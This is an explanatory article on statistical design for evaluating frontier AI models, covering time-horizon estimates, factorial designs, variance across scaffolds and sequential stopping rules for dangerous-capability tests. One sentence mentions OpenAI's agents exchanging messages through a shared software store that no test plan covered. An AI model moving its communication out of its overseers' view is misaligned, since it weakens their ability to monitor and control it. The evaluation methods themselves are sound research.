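Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI model, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same task therefore adds less information than the formula implies, so the evaluator needs many different tasks at each length.

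Human completion time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time, using 26 models and 228 METR tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who treats every tenfold rise as equal may mistake a small improvement for a large one. But Fithian's correction is based on AI results, so there is little evidence to support it for tasks those models can't do.

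### Models near the longest tasks

METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how METR's intervals changed. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
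|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Revised | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Revised | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

The extra long tasks roughly halved the ratio for Opus 4.5, but within weeks the ratio was large again for Opus 4.6, which passed 14 of the suite's 19 software-engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is still useful, at a little under half the estimate. But an evaluator who wants to show that a model is not capable of something depends on the upper end, which a ceiling effect makes nearly useless.

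With so few failures on long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. The changes improved the model's record, but they also made the curve steeper, because a few odd failures on easy tasks had made it shallower. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizon by up to 35%. The statistical model that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave all AI models the same slope, so an evaluator with few tasks near a new model's ability may do better to use a slope fitted to other models than to estimate a new one.

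The human times are also uncertain. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the other lengths were estimates. METR calculated that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, and correcting them might cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. So the trend is fairly safe to use in a forecast for the next model, but a decision that depends on whether a horizon is 10 hours or 20 needs better evidence.

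In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It raised that limit in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

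Some of the open-ended tasks were instead too hard. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If every model scores zero, the evaluator can't tell whether newer models are getting closer to a useful design. Grading the designs on a finer scale than useful or not useful might show progress earlier.

Raising the test's ceiling also takes more skilled work each time. Timing two specialists on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours requires 2,400 hours of work, even if every attempt succeeds.

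### When difficulty depends on the model

Every method so far assumes that a task is equally hard for all models of the same ability. Psychologists call a violation of this assumption "differential item functioning." According to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), the classical check compares groups after matching them on ability, which is difficult if group membership itself affects ability.

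The same problem arises with families of AI models. Suppose a new training method raises a model's ability from 0 to 2 on debugging tasks and leaves it at 0 on all others. A test split evenly between the two kinds of task would estimate the model's ability at about 1, a test of only debugging at 2, and a test without debugging at 0. All three estimates could have a standard error of 0.2, which doesn't reflect how much they disagree.

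The evaluator can look for such a shift by comparing pass rates across task types. With 50 tasks of each type, all of difficulty 1, the pass rates would be about 73% and 27%, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. If debugging had improved by only half a unit, a similar test would show a gap of about 12 percentage points with a standard error of 10, and the evaluator would probably miss it. An adaptive test needs a quota for each task type, or it may draw most of its tasks from the type that looks most informative.

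Li and colleagues estimated difficulties without data from 321 Mixtral models, then tested those models. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error was only slightly higher than for a random split (0.091 versus 0.084). But those models differ from the others mainly in architecture, and a new training method may matter more. Opus 4.6's result depended heavily on which tasks METR included. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut its time horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, while most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. METR traced nearly all of the difference to a few machine-learning optimization tasks, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Basing difficulty on human completion times doesn't prevent this, because the extra ability is specific to one kind of task.

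### Reading ability from transcripts

If an evaluator has no harder tasks left, transcripts of the easy ones may help. Two models can solve the same problem, one directly and the other after several wrong turns. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences predict success on harder tasks. It takes tasks that the three best models of one half-year all solved, and collects correct solutions to them by models from the next half-year. An AI judge compares these transcripts in pairs with those of older models whose abilities are known, and the results are used to predict each new model's ability on the unsaturated tasks.

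Over 16 new models, the mean squared error of the predicted abilities was 0.26, about a fifth of the baseline's. The baseline assumed that each new model was as good as the average older one, so predicting some progress would have beaten it too. An error of 0.26 is also fairly large. If the abilities are on the Rasch scale, testing a model on about 15 tasks that it had a 50% chance of passing would estimate its ability about as accurately, so a small reserve of hard tasks is more useful than a large collection of transcripts from easy ones.

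The method also failed when model ability jumped. Judges that had only models from late 2024 for comparison underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests on successive half-years. It also depended heavily on seeing a model's reasoning. Hiding it raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75 on security tasks and from 0.18 to 0.62 on coding. Developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning, so an outside evaluator may have to request access before testing begins.

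## Spreading trials across test conditions

A model's score can change with the prompt, the token budget (the amount of text the model may process on a task) or the agent software, and nobody knows beforehand which of these conditions will matter for a new model. Design of experiments is the branch of statistics for choosing which combinations of conditions to try. A condition that the evaluator varies on purpose is called a factor, and one combination of factor settings is called a cell.

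### All 32 combinations

Suppose an evaluator varies five factors with two settings each: prompt wording (short or detailed), tool access (with or without a web browser), token budget (small or large), scaffold (basic or elaborate) and language (English or Mandarin). There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of settings, called cells, and a test that covers them all is a full factorial design. With ten trials per cell, the test requires 320 trials.

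To estimate the effect of the browser, the evaluator compares the 160 trials that had one with the 160 that didn't. The other four factors are balanced across the two groups, so their effects cancel out. The evaluator can estimate the effects of those four factors from the same 320 trials. If success rates are near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points.

Changing one factor at a time from a baseline takes three times as many trials as the factorial design. It requires six setups, and each comparison uses only two of them, so a standard error of 5.6 points takes 160 trials per setup, or 960 in total. Giving the baseline extra trials reduces the ratio to 2.6 at best. The saving from a factorial design grows with the number of factors. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a depression trial that needed 632 people to test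 seven parts of a therapy at once, whereas seven separate experiments with the same power would need about 4,400.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time in every cell except those with both a browser and a large budget, where it succeeds 50% of the time. If the evaluator starts with no browser and a small budget, the success rate stays at 10% after each of the five changes, and that is the rate the evaluator reports. In the factorial test, the success rate averages 30% with a browser and 10% without, a gap about five times its standard error.

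A training example in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) shows the same pattern in a missile test with 16 shots. The average miss distance was 41 at long range and high airspeed, but between 9 and 11 in the other three combinations of range and airspeed. Testers who started at short range and low airspeed, then changed only the range or only the airspeed, would have seen no problem.

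Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that the scaffold and the scorer interacted in a test where agents extract trade data. The original scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission itself, and the original scorer checked the answer's format but not whether it was right. The researchers ran seven models on all four combinations of the original and new scaffolds and scorers. With the original scaffold, all seven models tied under either scorer. With only the scaffold changed, the models' work could differ, but the original scorer still misgraded it. The scores reflected how well each model had done the work only when both were changed, and in the full set of eight models they ranged from 0 to 0.974.

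When testing for a dangerous ability, the evaluator usually cares more about the most capable setup than about the average. But using the highest cell's score as the estimate exaggerates the danger. If the true success rate is 10% in all 32 cells, there is a 90% chance that at least one cell will have three or more successes in ten trials. The evaluator should use the factorial test to find the strongest setup, then run the threshold test on new tasks with that setup.

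### What the half fraction confuses

If each cell takes a lot of time or money to build, the evaluator can run half of them. To choose the half, the evaluator codes each factor's two settings as +1 and −1, multiplies the five codes for each cell, and keeps the 16 cells where the product is +1. Every factor is still balanced against every other.

In those 16 cells, the settings of any four factors determine the fifth. The browser's code always equals the product of the other four codes, so the measured effect of the browser also includes any four-way interaction among the other factors. Likewise, the joint effect of browser and budget can't be separated from the three-way interaction of prompt, scaffold and language. Statisticians call this aliasing. If the elaborate scaffold mishandles detailed prompts in Mandarin, the problem may appear in the analysis as an interaction between browser and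 budget. Running the other 16 cells separates the aliased effects, which repeating the first 16 can't do.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to study five changes to how a small language model is built and trained. One change, a gate on the attention layers, cut prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, but made no clear difference when averaged over the 16 combinations (an increase of 0.002 ± 0.004). The other four changes all helped on average, and their benefits mostly added up.

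Sengupta also ran every combination twice. With only one run each, the noise had to be estimated from the effects themselves, assuming that most true effects were zero. That estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation was about six times too large, which hid one of the four useful changes and several interactions. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a test of AI agents with 144 combinations, each run only once, so it has no repeats to measure the noise directly.

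A fraction saves setup work, but it doesn't make the trials more informative. Running 20 trials in each of 16 cells still compares 160 trials with 160. Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, proved that for a fixed number of trials, a fraction gives no gain in estimated precision on average. When a new cell needs only a different configuration file, as in many AI evaluations, the full 32 cells with ten trials each are the better choice because they avoid the aliasing with little extra setup work.

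### Tasks, days and servers

The evaluator also has to decide which tasks go in which cells. If 320 different tasks are assigned at random, differences in difficulty add noise to every comparison. Blocking, which means trying the same task under several conditions, removes much of that noise, as a paired comparison of two models does.

One convenient plan divides the 32 cells into four sets of eight, with every factor and every pair of factors balanced within each set. Each of 40 tasks is run in all eight cells of one set, which again makes 320 trials. In Miller's example, where differences between tasks make up a third of the variance, this blocking would reduce the standard error from 5.6 points to 4.6 if a factor had the same effect on every task.

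Conditions usually affect some tasks more than others. A browser, for example, helps with some tasks and not with others. If the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 40-task plan has a standard error of about 5.1 points. Running ten tasks in all 32 cells gives a standard error of 6.6 points, which is worse than using 320 different tasks. So blocking improves precision only if the test still has plenty of tasks.

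The order of trials should be random. DOT&E warns against firing all the short-range shots first and the long-range ones last, because the crew's improvement with practice would make the long-range results look too good. Even if an AI model doesn't learn between trials, websites change, servers slow down at busy times and developers update software. If all the Mandarin trials run last, the evaluator can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of language.

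Some factors are impractical to change at random for every trial. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a test of document-search systems in which the database had to be reset between groups of configurations. Because of the resets and limits on model use, the researchers ran only 167 of their 242 planned configurations and did not test one of the four settings of one factor.

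The usual solution is a split-plot design, in which the evaluator rarely switches the hard-to-change factor and randomizes the others within each period between switches. Each setting of the hard-to-change factor then needs several periods. Suppose scores drift from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the evaluator runs the basic scaffold on Monday and the elaborate one on Tuesday. The estimated difference between scaffolds has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many trials run each day. Using each scaffold on four days, in random order, lowers that minimum to 2.1 points. The browser and the prompt vary within each day, so the day-to-day drift doesn't affect the estimates of their effects.

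### Fewer cells, stronger assumptions

With more factors, even a half fraction becomes large, so evaluators may want a smaller design. The smaller it is, the more they have to assume. For five factors with two settings:

| Design | Cells | What it can estimate or find | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 32 | All effects and interactions | None about interactions |
| Half fraction | 16 | Single factors and pairs | Interactions of three or more factors are small |
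| Quarter fraction | 8 | Single factors | Pairs don't interact much either |
| Pairwise covering array | 6 | Failures caused by one or two settings | Such failures show up in the few trials run |

The quarter fraction is a screening design, meant to pick out a few important factors from a long list. DOT&E advises testers to list every factor that might matter, screen them with a small design, and then study the important ones in more detail. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) gives an example with seven factors in 16 cells. The 128 effects, including the overall average, fall into 16 groups of eight, and the test can estimate only each group's total.

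Screening can pick the wrong factor. In the earlier example, only the combination of a browser and a large budget helped. In one version of the eight-cell design, the scaffold is elaborate whenever the model has both a browser and a large budget, or neither. The elaborate scaffold then appears to add 20 points, although it has no effect. This is a serious weakness when testing a new model, because nobody has seen yet how the factors interact.

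One safeguard is to add cells after the screening. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four parts of a coding agent in eight cells, chosen so that interactions between pairs of parts couldn't distort the estimated effect of any single part. These cells left out the combination that the researchers expected to work best, so they added it.

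A covering array helps the evaluator find combinations of settings that cause failures. It guarantees that every pair of settings (or every triple, in a larger array) occurs in at least one cell. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two factors of three settings and two factors of two settings, where nine test cases cover every pair, while testing every full combination would take 36. According to *TestifAI* (2026), the method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors.

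Covering arrays come from testing ordinary software, where a faulty combination often fails every time, but a language model may fail only sometimes. If it fails in 10% of trials in one cell, a single trial will probably not reveal the problem, and the evaluator needs 29 trials in that cell for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator defines the factors. *M³-Test* (2026) gives the example of altering both the image and the text of a question. If the image alteration is one factor and the text alteration is another, pairwise coverage requires testing every image alteration with every text alteration. Splitting each alteration into two factors, type and severity, allows a smaller array, but some image and text alterations may then never be tested together.

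### Designs that depend on the answer

Two settings are often too few for a numerical factor such as the token budget. If success jumps once the budget passes a million tokens, trials at 100,000 and 300,000 will miss the jump. A space-filling design spreads trials over the whole range. With several numerical factors, a common choice is the Latin hypercube, which divides each factor's range into as many intervals as there are test conditions and places one condition in each interval. It assumes little about how the factors affect success, but the conditions lie far apart when there are many factors.

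An optimal design instead starts from a formula for the response and places trials where they will estimate its coefficients most precisely. If the formula is a straight line and the measurement has constant variance, the best placement doesn't depend on the coefficients' values. With pass-or-fail results, the best placement does depend on them, because trials provide little information under conditions where the system nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The evaluator therefore needs rough estimates of the coefficients before choosing the best design for a pass-or-fail test.

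For example, suppose each doubling of the token budget adds 1 to the log-odds of success, and the evaluator estimates from the last model's results that the new one will need 1.6 million tokens to succeed half the time. The D-optimal design for that guess, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the coefficients, puts half the trials at about 550,000 tokens and half at 4.7 million. If the new model is much more capable than expected and needs only 100,000 tokens to succeed half the time, it will succeed in 92% of the trials at the lower budget and 99.6% at the higher one, and the evaluator will learn little about how its success rate varies with the budget.

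Bayesian optimal design replaces the single guess with a prior. *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) treats the choice of design as a decision problem. The evaluator assigns a utility to what they might learn from the test, averages it over the prior, and picks the design with the highest average. This can take a lot of computation, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) reviews ways to make it practical.

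A plan with 50% efficiency needs twice as many trials as the best plan for the true curve. The second plan below treats 1.6 million and 100,000 tokens as equally likely and averages the logarithm of the efficiency over the two cases. The last column shows a case that the prior left out.

| Plan | Half succeed at 1.6 million tokens | At 100,000 | At 6,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the guess: 550,000 and 4.7 million | 100% | 12% | 0.2% |
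| Bayesian: 47,000, 400,000 and 3.4 million | 74% | 74% | 6% |
| Nine budgets spaced evenly by ratio from 1,600 to 6.4 million | 49% | 59% | 49% |

The Bayesian plan loses about a quarter of its efficiency if the guess is right and does six times better after the smaller jump, but it fails badly if the truth lies outside the prior. The evenly spaced plan is never the best in the three cases it was meant to handle, but it needs only about twice as many trials as the best plan in each. Those extra trials are reasonable for a model that may have jumped. A Bayesian planner could get similar protection by giving some probability to every budget in the range.

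If the evaluator leaves the prior out of the analysis, a wrong prior only wastes trials. A small pilot at evenly spaced test conditions limits that waste.

Estimating the whole curve precisely may also be the wrong goal. Ferry (2023), in *Experimental Design for Operational Utility*, argues that utility should measure what the knowledge is worth in use, in the same units as the cost of testing. Rough knowledge of something important can then be worth more than exact knowledge of something trivial. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the model succeeds at least 20% of the time with a million tokens should run most of the trials at a million tokens, whatever the rest of the curve looks like.

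### Where the variation comes from

Results from earlier models can show which conditions tend to matter most. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They split the variance of the results into components and checked them by leaving out one model at a time. The average shares were:

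| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between tasks in a benchmark | 33% |
| Differences between benchmarks | 26% |
| Unexplained, including differences between runs | 24% |
| Scaffolds doing better on particular tasks | 5% |
| Differences between models | 3% |
| Differences between scaffolds | 2% |
| All other combinations | 7% |

The small share for models doesn't make them hard to compare, because task difficulty largely cancels out when all of them attempt the same tasks. What disturbs a ranking is a condition that helps some models more than others. For models tested on one benchmark, the reliability of the ranking is

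σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/n + σ²(model × scaffold)/s + σ²(rest)/(ns)]

where *n* is the number of tasks and *s* the number of scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking has no error, and 0 means that it is pure noise. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except the one for model and scaffold, which only more scaffolds can reduce.

On the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models and between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking particular model-scaffold pairs. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability for ranking models by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

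New tasks are still better than repeated trials when the scaffold is fixed. But even a thousand tasks run with one scaffold measure only how the model performs with that scaffold. An attacker may build a better one, so an evaluator who has money for more trials should consider spending it on a second or third scaffold.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But the scaffold had large effects in opposite directions, which the average hid. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a scaffold that splits up each question and merges the partial answers lowered the safety score of Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A factor that helps half the models and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, which is another reason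 to keep a factor that made little difference to earlier models.

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions also changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, though the two versions used different scoring methods. The scaffold that splits up questions often dropped the answer options, so part of the apparent scaffold effect may have come from the change in format.

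Repeated runs can give similar overall scores but different results on single tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores from five runs of the same coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), three runs of Sonnet 5.5 on 26 engineering tasks gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score with the tasks held fixed. One run may be enough to report an average, but it can't show whether the model can do a particular dangerous task. Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate run-to-run noise from the rest of the unexplained 24%, because most combinations in their data had been run only once.

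### Factors that nobody varied

No design can estimate the effect of a condition that stays the same throughout the test. If every trial has a one-hour time limit, the results don't show what the model could do in ten hours. Randomizing the order of trials protects against conditions that drift during the test, but not against constant ones.

Sengupta ran into this while checking the training code. A fault let the model see the next word it was supposed to predict, but only when its internal layers were certain sizes. Tests on smaller layers had missed it. Similarly, the shared software store through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in July wasn't a factor in anyone's test plan.

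Testers can record a condition instead of varying it, which takes less effort. DOT&E describes two tests of a submarine's mine-detecting sonar in which the average detection rate was lower the second time. The testers had recorded the type of each mine, and comparing the results by type showed no significant change in the sonar's performance. The average fell because the second minefield contained a different mix of mines.

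Records are less helpful when they contain only a proxy for the cause. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance relevant to its rank, more than its architecture did. The submitter's name probably stands in for unrecorded differences in training, so an evaluator can't use it as a factor in the next test.

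Transcripts of failed trials are a better source of missing factors. If many trials run out of time, the time limit should become a factor. The evaluator can also set aside a few trials in which skilled people try to get the best result by any method. If they do much better than the best of the 32 cells, they have probably changed something the design left out.

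## Stopping a test early without raising the error rate

Under a fixed plan, the evaluator runs every trial, even if the answer is clear halfway through. This wastes the most trials when a model is far better than its predecessor, because a few trials are usually enough to show the difference. In a sequential test, the evaluator checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are decisive. The plan has to account for these repeated checks, because the error rates of an ordinary test hold only if the evaluator analyzes the data once.

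### Five looks at the 5% level

Suppose two models are equally good. An evaluator compares them after each fifth of the tasks and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Each look is another chance for a false alarm. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, the evaluator will wrongly declare one model better 14% of the time, and the rate rises to 37% with 100 equally spaced looks and 53% with 1,000. Five tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The rate for five looks is lower because each look reuses the earlier results.

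Stopping a test early needs no correction when the remaining tasks cannot change the verdict. Statisticians call this curtailment. In the 100-task test for a 20% danger threshold, the evaluator clears a model only if it succeeds on 13 tasks or fewer, so the evaluator can stop after the 14th success. A model whose success rate has jumped to 50% reaches that point after 28 tasks on average. The false-clearance rate stays at 4.7% because every model gets the same verdict as in the full test.

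An evaluator can also decide not to clear a model at any point in the test, for any reason, without raising the risk of false clearance. Clearing a model early is harder to justify.

### Wald's test, trial by trial

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model succeeds 50% or 60% of the time. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of concluding 60% when the truth is 50%, and a 10% risk of the opposite mistake. A fixed test needs 211 trials. Wald's test works like this:

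1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a success, multiply it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After a failure, multiply it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.
3. If the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05, or 18, stop and conclude 60%.
4. If it falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05), or 0.105, stop and conclude 50%.
5. Otherwise, run another trial.

The ratio compares the probability of the results so far at a 60% success rate with their probability at 50%. Either 16 successes or 11 failures in a row end the test.

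The average length follows from the logarithm of the ratio. A success adds 0.182 and a failure subtracts 0.223, so if the true rate is 50%, the logarithm falls by 0.0204 per trial on average. It ends near 2.89 in 5% of tests and near −2.25 in the other 95%, which averages −1.99. Dividing −1.99 by −0.0204 gives 98 trials. Similar calculations give the other averages:

| True success rate | Average trials, Wald's test | Fixed test |
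|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 211 |
| 55% | 160 | 211 |
| 60% | 118 | 211 |
| 90% | 20 | 211 |

Wald's test requires the planner to choose two success rates that matter for the decision and two error rates, but not to forecast the model's 90% success rate. The test ends quickly if the model's success rate is far outside the range between the two chosen success rates.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates as Wald's needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen rates. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, Wald's test saves 50% or more of the trials in a fixed test in many cases, but the proof doesn't cover true rates in between. If both error rates were 0.1%, a fixed test would take 936 trials, while Wald's would average about 1,170 for a model at 55%. The evaluator also needs spare tasks, because individual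 tests can run longer than the average. In the original example, more than a quarter of tests at 55% go past 211 trials. Gary Lorden designed a variant for this middle range. It runs two tests side by side, one comparing 50% with a value in between and the other comparing 60% with a value in between, and stops when either 50% or 60% is rejected.

For a danger test, the evaluator can compare the threshold success rate of 20% with an acceptable rate of 10%. Each success halves the likelihood ratio, and each failure multiplies it by 1.125. With a 5% false-clearance rate and 80% power, the evaluator clears the model if the ratio reaches 16 and refuses to if it falls to 0.21. The test takes about 52 tasks on average for a model with a 10% success rate, compared with 83 in the fixed test. For a model whose rate has jumped to 50%, it takes five or six on average.

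### A few planned looks

Evaluators who run tasks in large parallel batches can't stop after each trial, but they can use a group sequential plan. This allows a few looks at the accumulated results, usually equally spaced, and requires stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. With three looks, Pocock's plan requires 2.29 at each look, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires 3.47 at the first, 2.45 at the second and 2.00 at the last. With five looks, Pocock's threshold rises to 2.41, according to course slides from SISCER (2023), a summer school on clinical statistics.

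If a fixed comparison of two models needs 1,000 tasks for 90% power, an evaluator who plans five looks has to prepare 1,210 tasks for Pocock's plan but only about 1,030 for O'Brien and Fleming's. If the new model's lead is three times what the planner assumed, with the same variance, Pocock's plan stops at the first look 99% of the time, after 242 tasks. O'Brien and Fleming's plan stops at the first look only 44% of the time, but nearly always stops by the second, after about 410 tasks. Pocock's plan is therefore better when the lead may be much larger than assumed. If the lead is probably small, O'Brien and Fleming's plan lets the evaluator check early while adding only about 30 tasks to the maximum. In an example in *Sequential Analysis*, a fixed study needed 172 people. With two looks, a Pocock-type plan needed at most 190 people and an O'Brien-Fleming type at most 172. If the effect was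 as large as expected, they needed an average of 132 and 149 people, respectively.

Both plans fix the timing of the looks in advance, which is awkward if a server fails or a batch finishes late. Alpha spending allows the timing to change. The evaluator decides beforehand how much of the 5% error rate to use up by each stage of data collection, then recalculates the significance threshold at each look. In the chapter's example, researchers planned to look after 66, 132 and 198 people but had 76 by the first look. They could then use a threshold of 2.5% instead of 2.3% at that look, and 2.0% instead of 2.2% at the second. The decision to look must not depend on the results so far, because looking when they seem promising raises the error rate again.

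### Betting against every candidate value

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every trial and stop for any reason, without planning the checks in advance.

To build one, the evaluator imagines a bet against each candidate value of the success rate. Take 50%. The bettor starts with $1 and chooses a number λ before each trial. The trial then multiplies the money by

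1 + λ(x − 0.5)

where *x* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true rate is 50%, gains and losses balance on average, and the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, a bettor with a small positive λ tends to get richer. With λ = 0.4, a success multiplies the money by 1.2 and a failure by 0.8, just as in Wald's test.

A bettor who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, by Ville's inequality. Suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20. Their average final wealth can't exceed $1 because the game is fair, but it would if they reached $20 more than 5% of the time. So the evaluator rules out a candidate value once the bet against it reaches $20, and the values that remain form the confidence sequence. Statisticians call the bettor's money an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the candidate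 value is true.

The choice of λ affects only the speed of the test. If the true rate is 90%, a bettor with λ = 0.4 takes about 21 trials to rule out 50%, while one with λ = 1.6, the best choice for that rate, takes about eight. Nobody knows the best λ in advance, but the bettor can adjust it after every trial, as long as they choose it before seeing the next result. Earlier versions can guide the first bets. If performance has jumped since then, those bets may be poor and the test longer, but the error rate stays at or below 5%. The evaluator can also count the results of a pilot, since its trials are the first bets.

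The 14-task test for a 20% danger threshold is a bet of this kind. A bettor who stakes everything on the model failing each task multiplies the money by 1.25 when it fails and loses it all when it succeeds. Fourteen failures in a row turn $1 into $22.74.

Intervals that stay valid at every moment are wider than ordinary ones. One simple strategy divides the $1 evenly over every rate from 0 to 100% and bets each share as if that rate were the true one. It can detect a jump quickly, since ten successes in 20 trials are enough to rule out a rate of 20%. But if half of 385 trials succeed, the strategy's interval has a half-width of 8.6 points, compared with 5 for an ordinary interval. Narrowing the half-width to 5 points takes about 1,260 trials.

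| Method | What the evaluator fixes in advance | Width compared with an ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | Two success rates and two error rates | Gives a decision, not an interval |
| Pocock, five looks | Timing of the looks and maximum size | 1.23 times at every look |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | Timing of the looks and maximum size | 2.33 times at the first look, 1.04 at the last |
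| Alpha spending | How fast to use up the error rate | Close to that of the plan it imitates |
| Confidence sequence, evenly split bet | A betting rule | 1.7 times after 385 trials |

A fixed-sample test is the better choice when the evaluator needs a narrow interval and has the resources to run the largest sample that might be required. Confidence sequences are more useful when a rough estimate would be enough to make the decision and the evaluator can't predict how soon the test will provide one.

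### Savings on benchmarks

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to 206 models that process images and text. The models came from a leaderboard with 31 benchmarks, and the roughly 14,400 questions came from six of those benchmarks. Stopping once the half-width of the 95% interval reached 2.5 points took 20% of the questions. Stopping at 2 points took about 30%, and stopping at 1.5 points took about half.

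Most of that reduction in questions comes from accepting a less precise score. An evaluator who had planned to run only a fifth of the questions would have obtained an interval at least as narrow, without having to correct for checking results during the test. The advantage of checking is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess the variance beforehand.

Sequential testing helps more with comparisons, because the number of questions needed depends on the gap between the models. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. When two models were more than 2 points apart, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, the test typically used all the questions without separating them. Overall, the sequential test separated 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, though it could use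 12 times as many questions on a difficult pair. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for testing many pairs at once, so a ranking built from these comparisons has more than a 5% chance of containing an error.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values instead of planned looks. It also has a small model predict which answers a larger one will get wrong, then picks the questions likely to be most informative. The table shows how many questions evaluators had to grade to get a 95% interval of ±2.5 points.

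| Test | Standard betting method | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The improved method needs 54% to 62% fewer graded questions, but that is still two to four times as many as a fixed plan, which needs at most 1,537 for the same interval width. Its sampling rules also use the tested model's answers to the whole pool, so it saves grading but not trials. This makes sense when a human expert has to grade each answer, but not when each trial is a hacking task that runs for hours.

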